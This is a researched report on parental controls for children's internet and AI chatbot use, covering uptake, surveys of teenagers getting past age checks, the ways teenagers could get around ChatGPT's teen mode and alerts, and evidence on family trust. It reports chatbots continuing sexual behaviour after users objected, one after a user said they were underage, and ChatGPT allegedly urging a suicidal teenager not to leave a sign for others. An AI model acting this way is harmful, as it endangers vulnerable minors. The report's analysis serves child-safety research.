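A control can protect only the children whose parents use it, so its benefit to a whole population is the average protection it gives those children multiplied by the share of all children they make up.

share of all children spared = uptake × reduction in exposure where parents use the control

In the European survey, 23 percent of parents used a filter. If the filters accounted for the whole 6.7-point gap, they would have spared about 15 children in every 1,000, or 67 if every family had used one. Universal use would therefore have spared more children than doubling the protection in homes that already had a filter.

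Estimates of uptake vary with the country, the year and the wording of the question. In the 2005 American survey, 55 percent of families had put filtering or blocking software on the computer their child used most. In the 2018 British survey, 49 percent of parents of 14- and 15-year-olds said they used their provider's filters. British providers' defaults probably contributed to that figure. It isn't directly comparable with the European figure, which came from other countries, a wider range of ages and a different question.

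Far fewer families seem to use the supervision tools on social media, which generally require a parent and a teenager to link their accounts. In January 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that fewer than 10 percent of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on at the end of 2022, and that few of the supervising parents had changed any settings. The same month, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a US Senate committee that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million teenage users in the United States, or 2 percent, had linked their accounts to a parent's. Both companies' figures may have risen since then.

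The number of linked ChatGPT accounts is unknown. Torney and Radesky listed it as an unanswered question in August 2026, and Geo News' report on the figures OpenAI released in October doesn't include it. As on social media, a parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts. If uptake were the same as on Snapchat in 2024, even an alert system that never missed a crisis would reach the parents of only one teenager in fifty.

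Teen mode doesn't need a parent to turn it on, so its uptake depends on how well OpenAI identifies minors. It could apply to many children. In a 2026 survey by the Youth AI Safety Institute, 67 percent of American 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot, and 40 percent of the whole age group named ChatGPT. Some of these children are under 13, ChatGPT's minimum age, so they can be in teen mode only if they gave a false age or the system estimated it wrongly.

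### Why parents leave controls off

Torney and Radesky write that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. They give no figure, but the older studies support both reasons. Nearly a quarter of British parents in 2015 couldn't say whether they had their provider's filter. In Chile, most parents wanted more control over their child's internet use, but only about one in six accepted free help to get it.

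Gallego and colleagues offered several possible reasons for this. Some parents may already have had other ways to limit use, such as taking the computer away. Others may have needed in-person help setting up the software, or kept putting off a task that takes time now and brings benefits later. The trial wasn't designed to separate these explanations. But parents who received only the usage figures could act on them without installing anything, which may be one reason that message worked better.

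Overblocking could also discourage parents from using filters. In the Heritage Foundation survey, 61 percent said their filter interfered at least sometimes with their own or their child's searches for harmless material, and 56 percent said it blocked too much medical information. Tutor suggests that parents may turn off a filter that gets in the way and forget to turn it back on, or never start using one. This is plausible, but the survey included only people who were still using a filter, so it can't show how many others had stopped.

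Some parents leave controls off because they think their child no longer needs them. That decision may be sensible, and it probably explains at least part of the fall in filter use between the ages of 11 and 16. The fall also means that families use filters least at the ages when children are most likely to see the content filters are meant to block.

### What happens to children who use AI with parental controls

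Tests of AI parental controls have so far used simulated teenagers. Ersoz and colleagues and the Youth AI Safety Institute checked how ChatGPT responded and whether an alert arrived, but not whether the controls reduced harm to real teenagers. Neither the institute's assessment nor the reported results of OpenAI's first study of teenage use mentions a comparison of outcomes for children with and without these controls.

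The closest thing to a comparison of real users is OpenAI's finding that those with access to ChatGPT for Teens sent more education-related messages and used tools such as study mode. Geo News doesn't report how large the difference was or whom OpenAI compared these users with. The increase in messages could mean that teenagers were learning more, or that the new prompts and buttons led them to ask for more help with the same homework.

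OpenAI introduced the teen features gradually, which gave it a good opportunity to learn more. If it chose at random which accounts got them first, it could compare those teenagers with the ones still waiting, using a short, confidential questionnaire about distressing conversations, sleep, and whether they had talked to an adult about a problem. To test linked accounts, researchers could invite a random half of parents to link, then compare all the invited families, including the many who ignored the invitation, with those not invited. This would measure protection and uptake together, as the Chilean trial did, but detecting an effect on something as rare as a suicidal crisis would require a very large number of families.

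## How many teenagers get around controls, and how

In August 2007 the Australian government began offering families free web filters through its NetAlert programme. Within days, newspapers reported that a 16-year-old in Melbourne had got past one in about half an hour. He had reportedly left the filter's icon on the screen, so a parent would have thought it was still working.

The story shows that a capable teenager could defeat the filter, but not how many would. Circumvention means getting around a control, or avoiding it by using another service, account or device. The best figures on circumvention come from surveys done since the second half of 2025, when new rules in Britain and then Australia made online services do more to check ages. These surveys mostly cover age checks rather than filters, but they are still relevant because ChatGPT's teen mode also depends on identifying minors.

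### The British survey of 2026

Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required services to use "highly effective" age checks to keep children away from the most harmful content. In May 2026, BMG Research surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to DSIT's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), 39 percent had got past at least one age check, and another 14 percent had tried and failed. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 28 percent had succeeded, compared with 43 percent of older children.

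These figures cover every kind of age check, including weak ones where the child ticks a box or types a birth date and nobody verifies the answer. Strong checks include face scans that estimate age, identity documents, payment cards and outside verification apps. More than half of the children had encountered each type of weak check, while 45 percent had encountered at least one strong check. DSIT concludes that most of the reported circumvention involved weak checks, but it gives no separate success rate for strong ones.

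| What children reported | Share of all children | Checks probably involved |
|---|---|---|
| Got past at least one age check | 39% | All kinds, mostly weak |
| Tried and never succeeded | 14% | All kinds |
| Chose a service because it had no age check | 37% | None |
| Chose a service because its check was easy to pass | 34% | Mostly weak |
| Pretended to be someone else to pass a check | 24% | Mostly weak |
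| Made a device appear to be in another country | 10% | Mostly strong |
| Used a VPN to reach age-restricted services | 7% | Mostly strong |

The methods children described give a rough idea of how many got past a strong check. Among those who had pretended to be someone else, the most common method was a false birth date (45 percent). About 22 percent of this group, or 5 percent of all children, had used another person's identity details, an altered image or a disguise. Another 10 percent of all children had made their device appear to be abroad, which a tick-box check would not require. Together, the children who used these stronger methods make up at most about 15 percent of all children, well under half of the 39 percent. The estimate is loose, because many children declined to describe their method and 8 percent of all children had used some other one.

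A virtual private network (VPN) sends a device's traffic through a server elsewhere, so a website may treat a British user as a foreign one. About a quarter of the children had used a VPN, most often to keep their activity private. DSIT's percentages imply that about 3 percent of all children had used one to reach particular sites, apps or games that their school or home network blocked.

Other surveys also suggest that few children use VPNs to get past age limits. Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act* (2026) surveyed 1,270 British children aged 9 to 16 and found that 7 percent had done so over two months. VPN Trust (2026), an industry body, published a YouGov survey in which 1.4 percent of children had used a VPN to see content meant for older people, and 4.9 percent had used one either for that or to get around parental controls or school blocks. VPN companies have an interest in a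 low number, but even the highest of these estimates is far below the share of children who had got past a check by other means.

### Choosing a service without a check

Many children avoid age checks instead of trying to get past them. In the DSIT survey, 53 percent had deliberately chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check or an easy one. The share was highest at ages 13 to 15, at 58 percent.

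The figure probably overstates how many children were getting around a protection. Of those who picked a service with no check, 52 percent wanted online games and 32 percent wanted to shop. DSIT acknowledges that some may have had in mind sites that had no reason to check anyone's age. But 30 percent of the children who picked a service with an easy check were looking for adult content, such as violent or 18-rated material. They made up about one in ten of all the children surveyed.

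Of the children who had pretended to be someone else to get past a check, 71 percent found it easy. Children most often learned how from friends. DSIT's summary gives the share who learned from friends their age as 50 percent, and its detailed results give 59 percent for friends or others their age. Only about a fifth had worked it out themselves. One pupil like the boy in Melbourne may therefore be enough for many others at a school to learn the same method.

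Most of the children answered after a parent had answered similar questions and handed them the device. Some may have hidden what they had done, and others may have exaggerated it. In its *Report on the use of age assurance*, the regulator Ofcom judged that circumvention "appears low", but warned that children may not report all of it. Ofcom's judgment and DSIT's 39 percent could both be right, because many children could be typing false birth dates while few get past strong checks.

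### What children saw afterwards

Of the children who had got past an age check, 51 percent (20 percent of all children) said they had seen harmful content after doing so in the previous three months. In the same period, 53 percent of all the children had met harmful content or contact, many of them without getting past an age check, so the 20 percent figure does not measure the harm that circumvention causes.

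A better guide is the share of children who came across something harmful only after getting past a check. Among children who had got past a check and seen explicit sexual content, 35 percent had seen it only after doing so. The figure was 29 percent for messages from unknown adults, 22 percent for violence, 16 percent for self-harm and 13 percent for hateful content. A strong check might have spared some of these children, but most would still have come across the same kind of material elsewhere.

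Sexual content has the closest link with circumvention, but even that link is limited. The survey included 320 teenagers who had recently seen such content. Of these, 191 had got past an age check at some time, and 80 percent of the 191, or about 153, had seen at least some of the content after doing so. The rest of the 320, roughly half, reported seeing none of it after getting past a check. Their true share is probably higher, because the researchers recruited extra VPN users, who got past checks more often than other children.

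Even if a child saw some content only after getting past a check, that may not be why they saw it. A boy who wants to watch violent videos is more likely both to get past a check and to find such videos in other ways. Ekaterina Hertog of the Oxford Internet Institute similarly noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report on children’s circumvention behaviours online* that the survey is descriptive and cannot be used to answer causal questions.

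### Parents who help

In the September 2025 Internet Matters survey, 17 percent of parents said they had helped their child get past a check, and another 9 percent said they had allowed it or ignored it. Those who explained why said they understood the risks, knew their child and thought the activity was safe.

Children report much less help. In the DSIT survey, 4 percent of all children said that a parent had shown them how to get around a check. The two surveys covered different ages and asked different questions. A 10-year-old whose mother set up the account may also not think of that as getting around a check.

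The children's answers to Internet Matters also show why a stronger check at sign-up would not be enough. Thirty-two percent had got past an age limit in two months. AVPA, a trade body for companies that sell age checks, replied in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that the most common method was a false birth date, used by 13 percent of children. But at least 19 percent had used only other methods. Nine percent had borrowed someone's login and 8 percent someone's device, often perhaps a parent's or sibling's. A face scan at sign-up would not stop a child from borrowing an adult's account, because the scan would have correctly approved the adult who opened it.

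Parents were already helping children get around age limits 15 years ago. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13. Facebook avoided having to collect consent by banning under-13s. *Why parents help their children lie to Facebook about age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011) reports a July 2011 survey of 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14. More than half of the parents of 12-year-olds said their child had a Facebook account, and about three-quarters of those parents had helped to create it.

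Many of the parents didn't regard this as breaking a safety rule. About a third of those who thought Facebook had a minimum age took it for a recommendation. Most parents could imagine circumstances in which they would let their child join a service below its minimum age. boyd and colleagues argued that a law meant to give parents control had led companies to exclude children, which left parents to choose between refusing permission and helping their child lie.

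A false birth date can also weaken later protections. Parents may let an 11-year-old join with a birth date that makes her 13 only so that she can talk to her cousins. She will then appear to be 18 when she is 16, and a service that relies on that date will remove every protection for minors two years early.

### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The regulator, eSafety, initially applied the rule to ten platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram. The law doesn't penalise children who keep an account or parents who help them.

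By the middle of that month the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That total is a poor measure of how many children lost access, since one child can have several accounts and some of the accounts were inactive. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, before the rule began and about three months afterwards. The share with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. The share who had used one of the ten platforms in the past four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent.

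The difference arises because children can watch YouTube without logging in, or use a parent's or friend's account. One in ten children had lost all their accounts but still used at least one of the platforms. *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026), a later study, similarly reported that 85 percent of Australians aged 12 to 15 were still using social media six months into the ban.

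Most of the children who kept an account did not have to trick anyone to do so. The table lists the reasons given by the 357 children who still had an account, each of whom could choose more than one.

| Why the child still had an account | Share |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked for proof of age | 50.2% |
| The account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform's age check got the child's age wrong | 18.2% |
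| The child used another method, such as someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped | 10.9% |
| The child opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| The child used a VPN | 7.4% |

eSafety blames the platforms for this, and the children's answers largely support it. They also mean that the survey can't show how well strong checks work, because half of these children had a platform that had never asked them. VPN use and help from parents might become more common if the platforms started checking properly.

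eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) also describes platforms that let under-16s repeat the same age check until they got a result of 16 or over. If a face scan wrongly passed a 14-year-old one time in ten and each attempt were independent, five attempts would give the child a 41 percent chance of passing. Real attempts aren't independent, but a limit on retries would still close an easy way around the checks. Hutchinson's *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations* (2026) reports that the government was planning in October 2026 to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube for alleged breaches of the minimum-age rule.

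Parents reported a bigger drop in account ownership than children did. In a separate survey of 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15, reported in the same eSafety update, the share who said their child had an account fell from 49.7 to 31.3 percent. The two surveys covered different ages and weeks, which may explain part of the difference. But parents also seem to have known less about their children's social media use after the rule began. Among children who had used social media in the past four weeks, the share whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23 to 33 percent. Some children may have become more secretive, and some parents may have assumed the law was working.

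Children also used some other services more. The share who used messaging apps at least once a day rose from 40.5 to 52.3 percent, and the share who used Pinterest, which the rule did not cover, rose from 16.6 to 21.8 percent. Use of AI chatbots did not change significantly. The survey had no comparison group and its second round took place at a different time of year, so it can't show that the rule caused any of these changes. Since most children could still reach the restricted platforms, few had much reason to look for a substitute.

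### Getting around the controls on an AI assistant

None of these surveys measured how many teenagers get around an AI assistant's parental controls. The ways they could do so are fairly clear, though, and several resemble what children already do on social media.

The simplest way around ChatGPT's controls is to give an adult's birth date, which works if age prediction doesn't correct it. Age prediction did not correct the dates on the Youth AI Safety Institute's test accounts within a week. If British teenagers give false birth dates to AI companies as readily as to social media companies, age prediction will have many to correct.

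A teenager can avoid the alerts to her parent by opening a second account. ChatGPT notifies the parent if she unlinks her account, but not if she opens another and never links it. She can use the linked account for homework and the other for everything else. The parent still sees a working link, much like the filter icon that the boy in Melbourne left on the screen. If OpenAI recognises the second account as a minor's, teen mode will apply there too, but the parent still won't receive alerts about it.

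Other assistants are just as easy to reach. In a Pew Research Center survey of American 13- to 17-year-olds in autumn 2025, 64 percent had used an AI chatbot. Fifty-nine percent used ChatGPT, 23 percent Gemini, 20 percent Meta AI, 14 percent Copilot, 9 percent Character.AI and 3 percent Claude. These shares add up to twice the 64 percent who had used any chatbot, so users had tried about two services on average. A parent who has linked one account may therefore be supervising only part of a teenager's use. Most of these teenagers were probably not avoiding controls, which ChatGPT had only just introduced. But Anthropic's terms restricted Claude to adults, and some teenagers used it anyway, so a rule against minors doesn't keep all of them out.

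Teenagers can also use open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Anyone with a suitable computer can run a copy, and other companies can build apps on these models. A copy on a teenager's own laptop has no account to link, no age prediction and no company to send a parent an alert. Some open-weight models rarely gave unsafe answers in the tests by An and colleagues, so a teenager who uses one won't necessarily get worse answers. But users can also alter such a model to remove its refusals, and a parent would probably never find out. Running a model takes more effort than typing a false birth date, so this is likely to be the least common way around controls described here, though nobody has counted how many teenagers do it.

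Finally, a teenager can stay on the linked account and change the request, for example by presenting it as homework or as part of a story. Researchers would find this hard to measure even with full access to the conversations, because many teenagers really are writing a crime story or an essay on drug policy, and only the teenager knows which requests are sincere. An assistant would refuse a lot of honest schoolwork if it treated every such claim as a trick, but it would be easy to fool if it believed them all. A parent might not hear about the deception either, since OpenAI doesn't intend its violence alerts to cover fiction.

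### Controls that stop only some teenagers

A control can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined teenager, because many children aren't looking for the material it blocks and so have no reason to get around it. In the DSIT survey, 66 percent of the children who had recently seen violent content had come across it while scrolling, and only 8 percent had searched for it. Even for explicit sexual content, 40 percent had come across it while scrolling and 25 percent had searched for it.

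Age checks also put off some children who do want to get in. Internet Matters found that 34 percent of the children who had encountered one chose not to complete it. Some thought it was too much effort, and others realised that the content was for older people. This is better evidence of deterrence than children's predictions about what would stop them, because it reports what they did. The finding doesn't show whether they then went to another service.

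Children's own predictions support this. When BMG Research asked those who had got past a check what might make them less likely to do it again, 44 percent chose checks that were more accurate or harder to get around, 40 percent the risk of a permanent ban and 39 percent a message to their parents. Only 12 percent said nothing would. Children also rated strong checks as more effective. Of those who had uploaded an identity document or been asked for one, 86 percent thought the check worked, compared with 50 percent for a typed birth date. People often misjudge what they would do, so these answers are weaker evidence than the abandoned checks.

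The argument from accidental exposure applies only partly to an AI assistant, because a teenager asks for the assistant's answers. She may still get something harmful that she didn't ask for, such as a dangerous calorie target in reply to an innocent question about running, and teen mode can prevent that without her ever wanting to get around the controls. But a teenager who depends on a chatbot for company, or who wants help hiding an eating disorder, has a strong reason to look for a version with fewer limits, so the teenagers most likely to leave may be among those who most need the protection.

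Moving to another service can also turn a benefit into a loss. Suppose that 10 percent of teenagers get a harmful answer from an assistant without controls, that controls cut this to 5 percent, and that the figure is 20 percent on a less careful service. These numbers are invented. If a share *m* of teenagers leaves because of the controls, the overall rate is:

rate with controls = 5% × (1 − *m*) + 20% × *m*

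The rate stays below the original 10 percent as long as fewer than a third of teenagers leave. If 10 percent left, it would be 6.5 percent, and the controls would still prevent most of the harm they could. If half left, it would be 12.5 percent, worse than with no controls. The 53 percent of British children who had at some time chosen a service to avoid an age check can't be used as an estimate of *m*, because many of them only wanted a game and may have kept using the stricter services too. To estimate *m*, researchers would have to follow the same teenagers across several assistants before and after a company tightened its rules, as eSafety has begun to do with social media.

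## Family studies: trust, privacy and asking for help

Some British children who had got past an age check said that a message to their parents might deter them next time. That may be welcome, but the prospect of an alert could also stop a teenager from telling an AI assistant that she is thinking about suicide. Parent alerts on AI are too new for anyone to have measured this effect. Older research shows how parents find out what their children are doing, and what teenagers say they would do if a clinic might tell their parents.

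### What children wrote about parental control apps

In *Safety vs. Surveillance*, Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2018) searched 29,272 Google Play reviews of online safety apps for those written by children, often recognisable by phrases such as "my mom". They found 736, covering 37 apps, by reviewers aged 8 to 19. The children's reviews averaged 1.8 stars out of five, compared with 3.7 for the rest, which presumably came from parents. Seventy-six percent of the children gave one star and 14 percent gave five.

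In the unfavourable reviews, children complained most often about restriction (35 percent), followed by invasion of privacy (23 percent). Some had run into overblocking, including one who couldn't open a homework site and another who couldn't look up puppies. One child said they had grown apart from their father since he installed the app, and several asked why their parents didn't talk to them or ask to see the phone.

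A child who barely notices an app has little reason to review it, so these figures don't measure what share of children dislike parental controls. The few favourable reviews are still useful because they suggest when children will tolerate a control. Some teenagers wanted help to put the phone down. One had found ways around a pornography filter but didn't use them because they wanted to keep their parents' trust. Another would not have been allowed a tablet without the app.

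Few products of that period were built around such agreements. Wisniewski, Ghosh and colleagues listed the safety features of 75 Android apps in *Parental Control vs. Teen Self-Regulation* (2017). Of the 382 instances they counted, 89 percent helped parents to control a teenager and 11 percent helped teenagers to manage their own behaviour. Fewer than 1 percent supported discussion between parents and teenagers. These counts don't measure how well the features worked. Wisniewski and colleagues also mention a prototype called FamiLync, which parents and teenagers used together to limit their phone use. It reduced their use and improved their understanding of how each of them used a phone.

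### Why monitored teenagers report more trouble

*A Matter of Control or Safety?* (Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2018) reports a separate survey of 215 American parents and their 13- to 17-year-olds. Just over half the parents used an app to monitor their teenager's phone, at least rarely. The odds of using one fell by a factor of about three with each extra point on a five-point scale of how much autonomy parents allowed their teenagers. The odds doubled with each extra point on a scale of online victimisation, which teenagers reported themselves and which covered harassment, sexual solicitation, unwanted explicit content and breaches of personal information.

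Because the survey measured everything at once, it can't show that the apps make teenagers less safe. A mother may install an app because someone has been harassing her daughter, just as some parents turn on a web filter after finding pornography. Wisniewski also suggested to Gizmodo that relying on an app may be a symptom of parents who aren't much involved. The study doesn't show that supervision backfires, since stricter supervision in general went with less victimisation, but it also provides little evidence that the apps protected anyone.

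### How parents know what they know

For years, psychologists found that teenagers get into less trouble when their parents know where they are and what they are doing. Their questionnaires measured how much parents knew but not how they had found out, so the results couldn't show that monitoring works, although many took them as proof that it does.

*Parental Monitoring: A Reinterpretation* (Stattin and Kerr, 2000) studied 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents. It compared three ways parents might learn about their children's lives: asking, making rules that oblige the child to report, and hearing from the child unprompted. What children volunteered explained more of the link between parents' knowledge and good behaviour than the questions and rules did. The older view assumed that adolescents passively comply with their parents' demands, but *A historical overview of the field* points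 out that even toddlers often don't comply.

Well-behaved teenagers may have less to hide, and a survey taken at one time can't rule that out. Later studies followed families for longer. Smetana and Rote (2015) summarise them as showing that greater parental knowledge leads to less rule-breaking over time, while monitoring does not. Kapetanovic (2018), reviewing much of the same research, also describes voluntary disclosure as apparently the most important source of parents' knowledge.

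Some researchers think parents' own efforts matter more than this. A father who regularly asks about his son's evenings may get his son used to talking about them. Kiesner, Dishion and Poulin (2009) discuss results suggesting that monitoring works indirectly in this way, by encouraging disclosure, but that study had no data over time and couldn't establish whether monitoring or disclosure came first. Fletcher, Steinberg and Williams-Wheeler followed American teenagers for a year and found more support for parental control than Stattin and Kerr had.

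A parent alert gives parents information the child didn't choose to share. We can't tell from the Swedish findings whether this is as useful as what a child volunteers, because a child who talks to her parents may be protected partly by the relationship that makes her willing to talk.

### Privacy invasion and secrecy

Hawk, Keijsers and colleagues (2013) followed 497 Dutch adolescents and their parents for three years, starting when the children were about 13. When teenagers felt their parents were invading their privacy, both parents knew less about them a year later. For mothers, the data fitted a sequence in which teenagers felt their privacy was invaded, became more secretive and then told their mothers less. The team found no such sequence for fathers.

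The study is better evidence of cause than the app survey because the sense of invasion came first, but it still isn't an experiment. A girl who starts dating a boy her parents dislike may resent their questions and hide more from them, whatever her parents do. Hawk's team also measured how invaded the teenagers felt, and a phone check that outrages a teenager in one family can seem ordinary in another.

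Consent seems to explain part of that difference. Young people quoted in the Nuffield Foundation's *The monitored generation* (2025) were happy to let friends follow their taxi ride home, but objected to a parent who demands their location at all times as a condition of trust. Research described on the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Ekaterina Hertog* page found that young people accepted location tracking more readily than monitoring of their online activity, especially when family members tracked each other. Private school pupils reported the most parental controls and were more likely to say they used them to regulate themselves.

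Stoilova, Bulger and Livingstone found mixed results when they reviewed several dozen studies in *Do parental control tools fulfil family expectations for child protection?* (2024). Some studies found fewer online risks or less time online, some found no effect, and others found family conflict, loss of trust or lost opportunities for the child. Some families welcomed the tools, which tended to do more good when parents also talked with their children about what they did online. Many of the studies were surveys with the same weakness as the one on monitoring apps, so a tally of good and bad results doesn't show how often controls cause either. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) say the damage to relationships comes from overusing restriction and surveillance, which doesn't rule out moderate use of both.

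### When a clinic might tell a parent

For decades, doctors and nurses have had to decide when to tell a parent what a teenager has said. In a 2001 survey, published in JAMA in 2002, Reddy, Fleming and Swain asked 950 girls under 18 at Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin what they would do if the clinic had to tell their parents that they were seeking prescribed contraceptives. Fifty-nine percent said they would stop using some or all of the clinic's sexual health services, or delay tests and treatment for sexually transmitted infections. That figure includes the 47 percent of all the girls who said they would stop using every service.

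The rule in the question covered only contraceptives, but it would also have discouraged girls from getting tests that nobody proposed to report. A narrow AI alert could have a similar effect if teenagers don't know what it covers. A girl who has heard that ChatGPT "tells your parents" may not ask it about a missed period, even though no alert covers that.

Rachel Jones and colleagues asked 1,526 girls at clinics in 33 American states a similar question (JAMA, 2005). Sixty percent said a parent knew about their visits, and 79 percent of those girls said they would keep using the clinic for contraception if it had to notify parents. Only 30 percent of the girls whose parents didn't know said the same. Such a rule would therefore mostly drive away girls whose parents didn't already know about their visits.

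These answers concern a hypothetical rule, and girls who disliked it may have exaggerated their reaction. Evidence of actual behavior comes from McHenry County, Illinois, which in 1998 began to require a parent's consent before its health department would give minors contraceptives. Zavodny (2004) found that the share of births to women under 19 then rose compared with nearby counties. But a consent rule is stricter than an alert, and some other change in that one county could explain the rise.

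Ford and colleagues (JAMA, 1997) randomly assigned 562 Californian high school students to hear one of three recordings of a doctor's appointment. When the doctor said nothing about confidentiality, 53 percent of students said they would be willing to return. The figure was 62 percent when the doctor promised confidentiality with exceptions, and 72 percent when the doctor promised it without exceptions.

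The students only imagined being patients, and the gap between 53 and 62 percent is small enough to be due to chance. Still, the exceptions lowered the figure by about ten percentage points, and announcing them did no visible harm compared with saying nothing. One reason may be that teenagers who are told nothing assume that nothing is confidential. Mock and colleagues cite research showing that adolescents often fear that whatever they tell a health provider will reach their parents.

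The case for alerting parents is also stronger for suicide than for contraception. Doctors who promise a teenager confidentiality normally make an exception for serious danger, partly because a parent may be able to keep the child alive. Teenagers also stay silent for reasons other than fear of exposure. Gulliver, Griffiths and Christensen (2010) reviewed 22 studies of why young people don't seek help for mental health problems. The main barriers were stigma, failure to recognise the symptoms and a wish to cope alone, though worries about confidentiality came up repeatedly. Many teenagers who stay silent now would therefore probably do so even if there were no alerts.

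School monitoring is a closer parallel because software reads what students type. In a 2021 CDT survey, 80 percent of monitored high school students said monitoring made them more careful about what they searched for, and 58 percent said they didn't share their true thoughts or ideas because of it. Some of what they held back may have been insults or jokes about violence, which schools want to discourage. But students can't easily become careful about jokes without becoming careful about other things too, and the Camdenton student who was afraid to submit an unblocking request feared only being taunted. The survey didn't ask whether students had stopped looking for help.

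### What teenagers tell chatbots and what parents notice

Some teenagers confide in a chatbot because no person is listening. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a classifier judged likely to be by teenagers. One user could say things in the chat because nobody was there to judge. Another tried out different pronouns with a chatbot before using them with anyone else. Others valued getting support without asking permission or waiting for an appointment.

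Parents see little of young people's use of AI companions. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,489 posts about such use on two Reddit forums for teenagers with 139 on six forums for parents.

| What the post mentioned | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
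| AI replacing contact with people | 9% | 9% |
| Sexual or other age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the pattern to what parents can notice. Hours of late-night chatting leave a child tired, and a sexual message stands out in the log, but a conversation about a fight with a friend looks like any other chat. Parents mostly described responding with restriction (39 percent of their posts) or supervision (37 percent). Only 3 percent of posts mentioned using the chatbot with the child.

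Parents probably post when they have just discovered something alarming, which would inflate the share of posts about sexual content. Some were also writing about much younger children. An AI model sorted the posts, and its labels for emotional support matched human readers' labels only moderately well. The difference on emotional support is large enough that sorting errors are unlikely to explain all of it.

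Those posts support part of the case for alerts. If parents tend to miss emotional conversations, they are unlikely to notice when one turns into a crisis. But if alerts are reserved for emergencies, parents still wouldn't know about a teenager who relies on a chatbot every night and never mentions self-harm.

### What teenagers say about losing a chatbot

Companies and parents can also take an assistant away. Character.AI did this when it barred under-18s from open-ended chat, although *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that users could easily get around its restrictions by giving a false age.

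Some teenagers in the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected wanted sensible rules for younger users and no sexual material, but thought a total ban ignored the other reasons people used the apps. One had used an app to manage their mental health and lost access because they were a minor. Another left a service that asked for a face scan because they feared being hacked or identified. The researchers concluded from such accounts that users needed time to adjust and alternatives.

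The same posts contain good reasons for a parent to step in. One user woke to find the site down and had a panic attack. Others had given up sleep and schoolwork, or felt guilty towards a chatbot because they liked someone at school. Several described chatbots that continued unwanted sexual behaviour after users told them to stop, in one case after the user had said they were underage.

The researchers searched for posts that showed signs of dependence and distress, so the posts can't show how common either is. But they suggest that a sudden cut-off carries some risk for the most attached teenagers. Quiet hours on ChatGPT may be a sensible way to protect sleep, but it would help for parents to find out first whether their child relies on it at night and, if so, to arrange for someone the child can talk to instead.

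### What parents want to see and change

Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18 for *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*. They showed each parent up to 12 short AI-generated exchanges between a child and a chatbot. In one, the child asked how to get past the school's firewall; in another, how to start a small fire without getting caught; and in a third, the child just wrote "I love you".

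Twenty of the 24 parents worried about what the child's question might reveal, often more than they worried about the chatbot's answer. Fourteen said the chatbot should ask what the child meant, and 14 said it should explain what was wrong with the request. Sixteen wanted it to refer the child to a person, such as a parent or counsellor. Only six asked for a refusal with an explanation. Existing controls offer parents almost none of these options.

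Twenty parents also wanted alerts about worrying activity, 13 wanted full transcripts and eight wanted summaries. Parents could choose more than one, and often saw transcripts as an addition to alerts. Parents of younger children asked for transcripts more often, while parents of older ones tended to want only alerts. These preferences depended mainly on the child and hardly changed from one exchange to the next, although what parents wanted the chatbot to say changed a great deal.

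Half of these parents were talking about a child under 13, too young for a ChatGPT account, so parents of teenagers may want transcripts less than this group did. Showing people a dozen troubling exchanges also makes them more likely to ask for oversight. Driscoll and colleagues interviewed no children. A few parents raised privacy themselves. Some of them expected to monitor their children less closely as they grew up, so that a teenager could ask about something sensitive without fear of a parent reading it.

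### The case for alerts

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, who learned of those conversations only after his death, sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, he told ChatGPT that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave it out. His parents also allege that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI has denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died in February 2024, had also mentioned suicide to a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company.

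No one can know whether an alert would have saved either boy. But if the complaint is right, a company's computers recorded repeated warnings about a child while his family received none. It would be hard to justify that to a parent on the grounds of the child's privacy.

Families also can't count on noticing a child's suicidal thoughts themselves. Jason Jones and colleagues (2019) compared the answers of 5,137 American 11- to 17-year-olds with those of a parent. Half the parents whose children reported thoughts of killing themselves didn't know about those thoughts. Parents have been found to learn most from what children volunteer, but suicidal thoughts are among the things children are least likely to volunteer.

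A parent can also sit with her son through the night, lock away medicines or a gun, and drive him to a hospital. A chatbot can't do any of this. It can recommend a hotline but can't make sure he calls. Some teenagers may also want to be found out. The message about leaving something in his room reads like an attempt to tell someone without having to say it.

### The case against alerts

An alert works only if the teenager keeps talking to the assistant. The clinic studies suggest that the teenagers most likely to stop are those whose parents don't already know, and so would learn something from an alert. Teenagers who stop also miss the assistant's advice, which for a teenager in crisis is usually, in ChatGPT's case, to talk to a trusted adult. Those who move to a service without alerts may get worse advice.

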